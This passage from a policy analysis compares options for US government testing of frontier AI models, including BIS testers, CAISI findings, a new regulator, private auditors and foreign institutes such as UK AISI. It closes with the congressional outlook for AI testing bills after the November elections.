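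MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell proposed in October that the United States work with allies on common AI safety standards and ways to share information. Common standards would make foreign results easier to use, because a result such as "no universal jailbreak in 100 hours" would mean roughly the same thing in London and Washington. The British institute also has more staff than CAISI and has reported flaws in several American models, so BIS would get good work at little cost.

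Congress might object that relying on UK AISI's tests would leave part of American national security to a foreign government. BIS could answer that it would accept only the test results and that American officials would still judge what they mean. For example, if UK AISI reported that a jailbreak worked on 15 of 20 hard tasks, Lutnick would decide whether that was too many. The United States would still have to run some tests itself, such as those that use secret knowledge of foreign hacking tools.

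The 737 MAX also shows the risk of trusting another country's work. Before the crashes, foreign regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's certification. China grounded the plane on March 11, 2019, and European regulators followed the next day, both before the FAA did. The European agency then reviewed the plane itself and cleared it in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. Foreign institutes are more useful as a second opinion than as a substitute, since two teams with different methods may notice different problems.

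MOFCOM may unintentionally come to rely on foreign testers. If some of the organizations behind its top-ten test are American or British, foreign researchers could help determine which Chinese models need an export license.

### How the five compare

The table gives each arrangement as it would probably work in practice. The costs are rough.

| | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Accountability | Cost to the government | Who answers for a mistake |
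|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers at BIS | Low at first; depends on hiring | Weak, because they work for the deciding agency | Hours or days for a simple attack | Mostly internal | About $12 million a year for 30 people | BIS |
| Written CAISI finding | High but overstretched | Open to White House pressure | Days; slower for a full test | Good if Congress or the public can read the finding | Up to $100 million a year under the June draft | CAISI for the test, the Secretary for the decision |
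| Specialized regulator | High once it has hired staff | Depends on its legal protection | Up to 90 days under S.5616; emergency powers could be faster | Reasons and appeals | High | The head of the regulator |
| Private auditors | Varies a lot | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Scheduled audits; little use in an emergency | Depends on access to their records | Low, apart from supervision | Unclear; possibly a matter for the courts |
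| Foreign institutes | High at UK AISI | Free of Washington but not of its own government | Days if it already has access | Little control for Congress | Low | The US agency that relied on the result |

Requiring the written finding would have changed the June decision most for the least effort, because CAISI already existed and had tested Anthropic's models. Lutnick could still have acted that evening, but he would have had to say whether CAISI agreed with him. The finding would be more useful if BIS had a few specialists who could understand it. Auditors and foreign institutes could then supply more evidence before a crisis, when there is time to question it.

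### Prospects after the November elections

The new bills seem unlikely to change the arrangement soon. Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to pass many bills in the House, but most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. If every member voted, overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

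Some supporters hope to act before January. Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act during the current session. Obernolte told an industry conference in September that several AI bills could become one package for a December floor vote. The bill he wrote with Trahan has since become more complicated because the revised FRONTIER Act would keep state laws that give people stronger protection. He has not formally joined the revised bill.

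The technology industry prefers a single national set of AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the trade group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate depends on the group's assumptions, mainly that AI would spread faster and produce more tax revenue. It has little bearing on who should test AI models, but disagreement over state laws could delay a bill even if most members of Congress support its testing provisions.

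Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for agreement between the parties but describes the scope and timing as uncertain. House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety that plans to use its contacts in industry and government to investigate incidents quickly. The caucus could ask good questions about the next emergency order, but it too would rely on other people's tests.

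Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers almost immediately, but that most of its other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the Secretary could stop a model that spring, but most of the new system for testing models would not begin until September 2028.
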